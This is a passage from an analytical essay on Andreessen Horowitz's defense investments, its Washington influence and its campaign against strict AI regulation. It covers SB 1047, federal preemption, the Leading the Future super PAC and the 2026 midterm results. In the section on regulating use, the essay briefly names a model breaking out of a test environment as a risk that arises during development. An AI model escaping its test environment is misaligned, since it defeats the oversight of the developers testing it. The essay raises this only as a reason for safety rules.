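A developer may also know things that its customer doesn't. Amodei justified the weapons limit by saying that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The theologians contrast this with Waymo, the self-driving car company, which publishes evidence that its cars are safe. Amodei could be wrong about reliability, and nobody elected him. But "any lawful use" is a weak safeguard while Congress leaves most of the rules on autonomous weapons to the Pentagon, because the department that wants to use the system also writes the policy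 on it. The case for developer limits would be much weaker if Congress passed a clear law.

Ulevitch's position also suits a16z financially, because the firm owns shares in Anthropic's rival OpenAI, which Hoffman describes as much more conciliatory toward the Pentagon. That doesn't make him wrong, and many people without a stake in OpenAI agree with him.

### Changing how the Pentagon buys

Boyle criticized Pentagon buying before she joined a16z. Acquisition Talk's *The investment thesis behind Anduril* (2021) quotes her as saying that Anduril's customer "doesn't know how to buy commercial products off the shelf". In 2022 she focused more on asking officials to back a few big winners than on asking Congress for new rules.

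Since then the rules have moved much closer to what she wanted. In April 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to look first for commercial products and to favor flexible agreements that avoid many of the usual contracting rules. That November, Hegseth announced that senior executives would each manage a group of related programs, with more freedom to trade cost and performance for speed. The defense authorization act that Congress passed in December wrote that executive role into law and exempted many newer suppliers from some of the accounting requirements that the primes face. In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy to make the military "AI-first".

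The evidence connects a16z to a general push for commercial buying, but not to any particular clause in these changes. The changes fit what Boyle wanted, but many others wanted the same. Congress first told the Pentagon to prefer commercial products in 1994. An expert panel that Congress set up recommended simpler buying rules in 2019, and Palantir and Anduril ran their own campaigns for reform. a16z says "new acquisition pathways" partly explain its companies' speed, but it doesn't claim to have designed them.

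Buying rules are also probably not the main obstacle. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, used autonomous drones as a case study and sorted the barriers to military AI into eight bottlenecks. Slow bureaucracy is a serious barrier, but so are military culture, weak industry and the technology itself, since drones still need a lot of help from their pilots.

Steckler also considers a total war with a country such as China, when officials would rush approvals and money would be plentiful. Most barriers would shrink, but American factories would still lack replacements for Chinese drone parts, and the services would still have to redesign their doctrine, training and supply lines. This suggests that buying rules are not the main problem.

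Even Anduril's president, Chris Brose, puts only part of the blame for thin munitions stocks on procedure. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he blamed decades of procurement choices, limited factory capacity and too little competition, and said the core issue was leadership as well as process.

Like Boyle, Steckler wants officials to take more risks, but he recommends investing in small, specialized firms, including foreign ones, and dropping failures quickly. The few big winners Boyle favors would be harder to drop. Steckler also warns against gutting the Pentagon's capacity to test weapons. Hegseth had already cut the staff of its operational testing office by about half in May 2025. Buying faster with fewer testers could put weapons into soldiers' hands before anyone knows how they fail, and Anduril's trouble in Ukraine shows why that matters.

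### Access to Washington

a16z describes itself as a bridge between Silicon Valley and Washington, and promises its companies introductions as well as money. Its main event is the American Dynamism Summit, which it held in Washington for the fourth time in 2026. Emma Green of The New Yorker described the 2025 summit, where members of Congress and Defense Department officials sat among founders and investors and gave Vice President JD Vance a standing ovation.

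Vance's speech was mainly about the two wings of Trump's coalition, technology investors and populists. He argued that they could work together because reliance on cheap foreign labor had held back innovation, and new technology would help American workers. Boyle had known Vance since he worked in venture capital and had hosted a party for his 2016 memoir. The summit is good evidence that a16z can bring powerful people together with the founders it backs, but poor evidence that any policy changed as a result, since Vance held these views long before he was vice president.

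In June 2026 Hegseth named Andreessen to the Defense Policy Board, a panel of 13 that advises Pentagon leaders on strategy, the makeup of the armed forces and modernization. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs* that the appointment is legal but that Andreessen's firm has billions of dollars at stake in decisions the board helps shape. His financial disclosure is not public.

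Andreessen holds the seat personally, and the board advises the Pentagon but doesn't award contracts. Federal law also bars such advisers from working on specific matters that affect their own finances, but it generally doesn't cover broad questions of strategy, which can be worth more to an investor than a single contract. For example, if the board advised the Pentagon to buy many cheap drones and fewer large ships, Anduril and Saronic would probably gain even though the advice named no company. Publishing Andreessen's disclosure would let outsiders judge how serious the conflict is.

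The wider firm also writes policy proposals. In November 2026 Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official who is now a general partner and head of global affairs at a16z, published a plan to defend power, water, banking, communications and hospitals against AI-assisted hacking. EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz proposes AI cyber defense for critical US operators* reports that the plan would require company chiefs to take control systems off the open internet and show that essential operations could run by hand for 72 hours. The plan would also use AI to help find weaknesses and write fixes.

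These are real obligations that a firm opposed to all regulation would not have proposed. But regulators would accept statements from company boards in place of duplicate audits, and companies might get temporary protection from lawsuits. The plan would also create demand for the AI security tools that a16z's companies sell.

### Militarism and private risk

William Hartung and Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained foreign policy, accuse Boyle and Ulevitch of promoting a new-age militarism without safeguards. In October 2026, the libertarian magazine Reason made a related complaint about the whole industry, rather than a16z in particular, in a review of Sharon Weinberger's book *Valley of Death*. Weinberger argues that tech companies and the military have transformed each other, and that entrepreneurs now plan around taxpayer-funded contracts. The investor Clayton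 Williams told her that five years ago all his drone companies wanted to make deliveries for retailers such as Walmart, but that they now get 90% of their revenue from the military.

That shift has causes besides investors' ambitions. Boyle says the war in Ukraine changed how young people see defense work, and a drone company would have followed the demand even without an essay about American Dynamism. But the critics are right that people who profit from military demand are now helping argue for more of it.

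Dan Berkenstock and Maggie Gray argue for venture-funded defense in the Hoover Institution's *Venture Capital and National Security*, published in November 2026. They write that startups have given the military a privately financed reserve of companies that can design and field new systems at commercial speed, while investors bear much of the early cost and risk. Saronic fits this description because it began building ships at its own risk. Hadrian may not, because if it gets the Pentagon loan, taxpayers will bear much of the risk of its expansion while a16z and the other shareholders keep most of the gains.

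## The campaign against strict AI regulation

Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against strict AI regulation belongs to the whole firm and its two founders, not to the American Dynamism practice. Collin McCune, the head of government affairs, leads the lobbying, and Andreessen and Horowitz have put tens of millions of dollars into elections. But the campaign and the practice both rest on the argument that the United States must stay ahead of China in technology to remain safe.

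Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, wrote that American technology, wealth and military power reinforce one another. "Little Tech" is their name for startups, as opposed to companies like Google. McCune (2025), in *The Precautionary Empire*, linked these subjects more closely, describing AI, crypto and manufacturing as parts of one system and complaining about both AI bills and the 18 to 24 months that defense startups wait for a contract. On this view, startups keep the country strong, so rules that slow them down weaken it.

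Andreessen Horowitz's argument that strict AI regulation would give China an advantage holds only if American rules slow American companies more than Chinese rules slow Chinese ones. Since 2023, China has required a security assessment before companies offer many kinds of chatbot to the public, and US federal law has no equivalent. An American rule could still be expensive enough to matter, but the firm would have to show that for each rule.

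### Regulating use instead of development

Andreessen set out his views in two essays in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because software is not alive and doesn't want anything. He thought the greater danger was that China would dominate AI first. He also predicted that AI would reduce deaths in war by helping commanders make better decisions. Boyle and Stephens made a similar argument three years later.

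In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he opposes. He is right that delay does harm, since patients must wait an extra year for a drug that AI discovers a year late. But this is a good argument against slowing down only if the chance of a catastrophe is very small, because a pause might save lives by preventing one. He answers worries about catastrophe by saying that software has no wants, but a program can pursue a harmful goal without wanting anything, and people can use it to do harm.

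Andreessen also borrowed an old idea from economics, "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was wrong, and bootleggers profited from it. In his version, sincere people worry about AI safety while large companies use their worries to win rules that keep out competitors. McCune makes the same argument and compares AI bills to the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, after which more than a thousand community banks closed. (The number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so it is hard to tell how many of those closures the law caused.)

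The firm's slogan for its alternative is *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, which Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, used as the title of a 2025 post. Under this approach, the government would prosecute people who use AI to commit fraud and enforce civil rights law against lenders whose software discriminates. McCune adds that regulators should have to prove a rule is necessary before it takes effect.

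This works well for many harms. A bank that rejects applicants because of their race does the same wrong with or without AI, and the law can punish it afterwards. The main objection is that some dangers arise before anyone uses a finished product. A foreign government could steal a model from the company that is training it, or a model could break out of a test environment. Punishment afterwards is also a poor remedy for a disaster such as an engineered pandemic, because no company could pay for the damage.

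McCune answers that much of this is speculation about "killer robots", that existing law already covers AI, and that only large companies can afford to comply with rules on development. The cost to small companies is a good reason to exempt them, but a weaker reason to exempt everyone, including the handful of companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

Two of McCune's examples also weaken his case, because the drug and aviation industries both grew under rules on development. He says AI startups should be free to experiment, as in medical trials, but American drug companies need government permission before they test a new drug on people. He says the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 helped aviation by replacing a patchwork of rules, but under that act federal officials also certified aircraft designs before airlines could use them.

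By December 2025 the firm had softened its position slightly. Its proposals for a federal law included a light rule on developers themselves, a national standard for what they must disclose about their models.

### Open-weight models and the House of Lords

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. a16z has defended these models since 2023. It argues that they let startups build products without paying a large company for access, and let outsiders look for flaws. The firm also has money at stake, since it led a large investment in the French open-weight developer Mistral in December 2023.

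Open-weight models are the hardest case for a policy that regulates only how AI is used. A developer can cut off a criminal who uses its model through a website, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Open weights also complicate the firm's argument about China. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. The firm could reply that China would have built such a tool anyway. That is plausible, but it would mean that American restraint and openness both matter less than a16z suggests.

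Critics often call AI models black boxes because nobody can explain how they reach their answers. In written evidence to a House of Lords committee in 2023, a16z claimed that recent advances had "resolved" this problem and ensured the integrity of open-source models.

People who study the inside of models pointed out that this was false. In May 2024, Anthropic's researchers reported finding millions of concepts inside one version of Claude. They said these were only a small part of what the model had learned, and that finding the rest with the same method would take far more computing power than training the model had. Amodei wrote in 2025 that developers still did not understand how their models work. Publishing a model's weights helps outsiders do such research, but it does not explain what the weights mean.

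### California's SB 1047

The firm's first big legislative fight was over SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The final version, from August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions of them if the modification cost more than $10 million and used about a third as much computing power. No publicly known model had clearly crossed the main threshold at the time.

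Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage, and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

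a16z argued that the bill would burden startups, discourage open-weight models and make developers liable for other people's crimes. Martin Casado, a general partner who invests in AI infrastructure, said founders were reluctant to move to California because the bill suggested the state preferred laws based on science fiction. Wiener accused the firm and Y Combinator, a startup investor, of spreading false claims, including that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse.

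The claim that developers could go to jail was the least accurate. An early draft of the bill made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires a deliberate lie, and the legislature removed that provision in August.

The claim about startups was mostly wrong for the final bill, since very few startups spend $100 million on one model. McCune wrote in 2025 that "some versions" would have affected research labs and hobbyists. He has a point, because the original bill had no cost threshold and also covered models that performed as well as the largest ones, which might have included much cheaper models as the technology improved.

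McCune also called the bill a ban on open source, which it was not. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer still controlled. But a developer that published its weights could have faced a lawsuit if someone made a cheap modification and used the modified model to cause a disaster, even though the developer would have had no way to watch for this or stop it. A cautious company might well have kept its weights private as a result, and this was a16z's best objection to the bill.

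The big companies' positions on SB 1047 count against Andreessen's bootlegger theory. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, though they could have afforded to comply more easily than anyone. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the August amendments, said the final bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a company would use a model in a high-risk setting, which resembles a16z's view. His first objection is close to the opposite of that view, because a bill that covered smaller models would have reached more startups.

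### From state bills to federal preemption

After the veto the firm turned increasingly to Washington, where it wanted preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The firm and OpenAI both supported the idea, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

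The firm usually argues that startups cannot follow fifty sets of rules. McCune counts more than 1,000 AI bills across the states and Congress in 2025. Most bills fail, though, and states adopted only about 100 AI measures that year, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. A hundred measures could still burden a small company, but this is an argument for one national rule, which could be strict or loose. The moratorium would have blocked the state rules without replacing them with a national one.

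President Trump tried another route in December 2025, when he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold some of their broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules. The White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026. As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a general law overriding state AI rules.

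a16z had friends in the administration by then. Sriram Krishnan, a former general partner, became a White House adviser on AI policy. Scott Kupor, the firm's first employee, became head of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. In March 2026 Trump appointed Andreessen to his council of advisers on science and technology, three months before Andreessen joined the Defense Policy Board. Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*, describe the firm as a key adviser on AI to White House officials and Republican congressional aides.

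Officials probably heard the firm's arguments through these connections, but it is harder to tell whether the arguments changed their minds. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, came from a different venture firm and already held similar views. Even with the president's support, the firm did not get preemption through Congress.

Meanwhile, states passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. McCune said the law included some thoughtful allowances for startups but still made the mistake of regulating development. Perault and the firm's chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, argued that such state laws may be unconstitutional because they burden commerce in other states.

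New York's RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores co-wrote, originally went further than California's SB 53 and would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. The two laws weaken the firm's case on frontier safety in particular, because they exempt nearly all startups and a company that complies with one has already done most of what the other requires.

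### Leading the Future

In August 2025, a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The group wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook that overrides state laws. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, present these policies as crucial in the race against China, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

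News reports differ on whether the firm or its founders funded Leading the Future. The group's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) records a $25 million payment on August 22, 2025, from A16Z Capital Management LLC, the firm's management company. Two more entries attribute half of that payment to Andreessen and half to Horowitz. A second filing, in the Federal Election Commission's *Itemized Receipts*, shows another $25 million from the same company on February 11, 2026, attributed the same way.

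The total is therefore $50 million, or $25 million from each founder, and the filings show no separate gift from the firm. Under the FEC's *Partnership and LLC contributions*, a partnership that attributes a gift to only some of its partners must deduct it from those partners' profits. So the founders should have borne the cost, even though the payments went through the firm's account. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* accordingly lists the payments as individual donations.

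The firm has still treated the super PAC as its own project. McCune said at the launch that a16z aimed to use it to support politicians who understand the promise of AI. The firm also has a large stake in the outcome, since its portfolio includes more than 142 AI companies, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. The Engadget article *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* cites a New York Times analysis that found the firm and its founders had given $115.5 million in political donations for the 2026 cycle. That included $47.5 million for Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that Leading the Future modeled itself on.

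Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Brockman is president of OpenAI, one of the most valuable private companies in the world, which makes him an odd ally for a campaign in the name of Little Tech. Startups and large developers can both benefit from lighter rules, but that is a different argument from saying that small companies need protection from big ones.

Leading the Future said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker of political spending, finds only $80.8 million in public filings. The rest may be pledges, or money given to the network's nonprofit arm, which does not have to name its donors.

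### The race against Alex Bores

Bores ran for Congress in 2026 in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, and Leading the Future made him its first target. It spent $8.2 million against him in the Democratic primary, more than on any other candidate. Public First, a rival network that favors stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting Bores, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two sides' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

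Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The result kept a prominent opponent of Leading the Future out of Congress, but the district will still send someone who wants safety rules. Lasher was a former aide to Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and had strong local support. Nobody can say whether Bores would have won without the ads against him, or done worse without the larger sum spent to support him.

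The result is therefore weak evidence that the money worked, and equally weak evidence that voters rejected AI regulation. Leading the Future may have cared more about the effect on other politicians. If state legislators stop sponsoring AI bills because they fear an $8 million attack, the campaign against Bores succeeded, even if it changed no votes in Manhattan. It may have failed if they instead conclude that Public First will defend them.

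### The November results

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) counts three competitive races that the group took part in. Its candidates lost all three: Darline Graham's Senate race in South Carolina, and House races in Montana and North Carolina. Its winners were all in safe seats except Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat in Florida. If his race is counted as competitive, the group won one of four.

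A super PAC with a record like this can still report a high success rate, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows with Fairshake's results. Fairshake's spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56%. The favorites would probably have won without the money, so including them raises the success rate without showing that the spending had any effect.

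Donors still have reasons to spend on safe seats. A member of Congress who received help may be more willing to take a donor's call, and a candidate who is sure to win will be there to vote. But this spending buys goodwill and is not evidence that voters agree with a16z about AI.

Counts also differ in which groups and elections they include. White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), published the morning after the election, found that crypto and AI super PACs had together lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. Much of the super PACs' money was Fairshake's, so this count is a poor measure of how Leading the Future did.

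The candidates' party explains these results better than AI money does, so the losses don't prove that its money backfired either. All three of its losing candidates were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Most of the Republicans that Public First backed also lost, while the Democrats it backed won.

Leading the Future also faced richer opposition than Fairshake had in 2024. Gage puts spending by groups that want stricter rules at $44.4 million, against $27.9 million from the industry's side. (Citation Needed's tracker has $37.6 million for Leading the Future's network alone, so the gap may be smaller.)

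Still, 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll that Gage cites said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won, although Leading the Future's network had spent about $5 million on Graham. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

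Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028. Its opponent Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat in San Francisco with Public First's support, so he will have a vote on any federal bill that would override California's laws.
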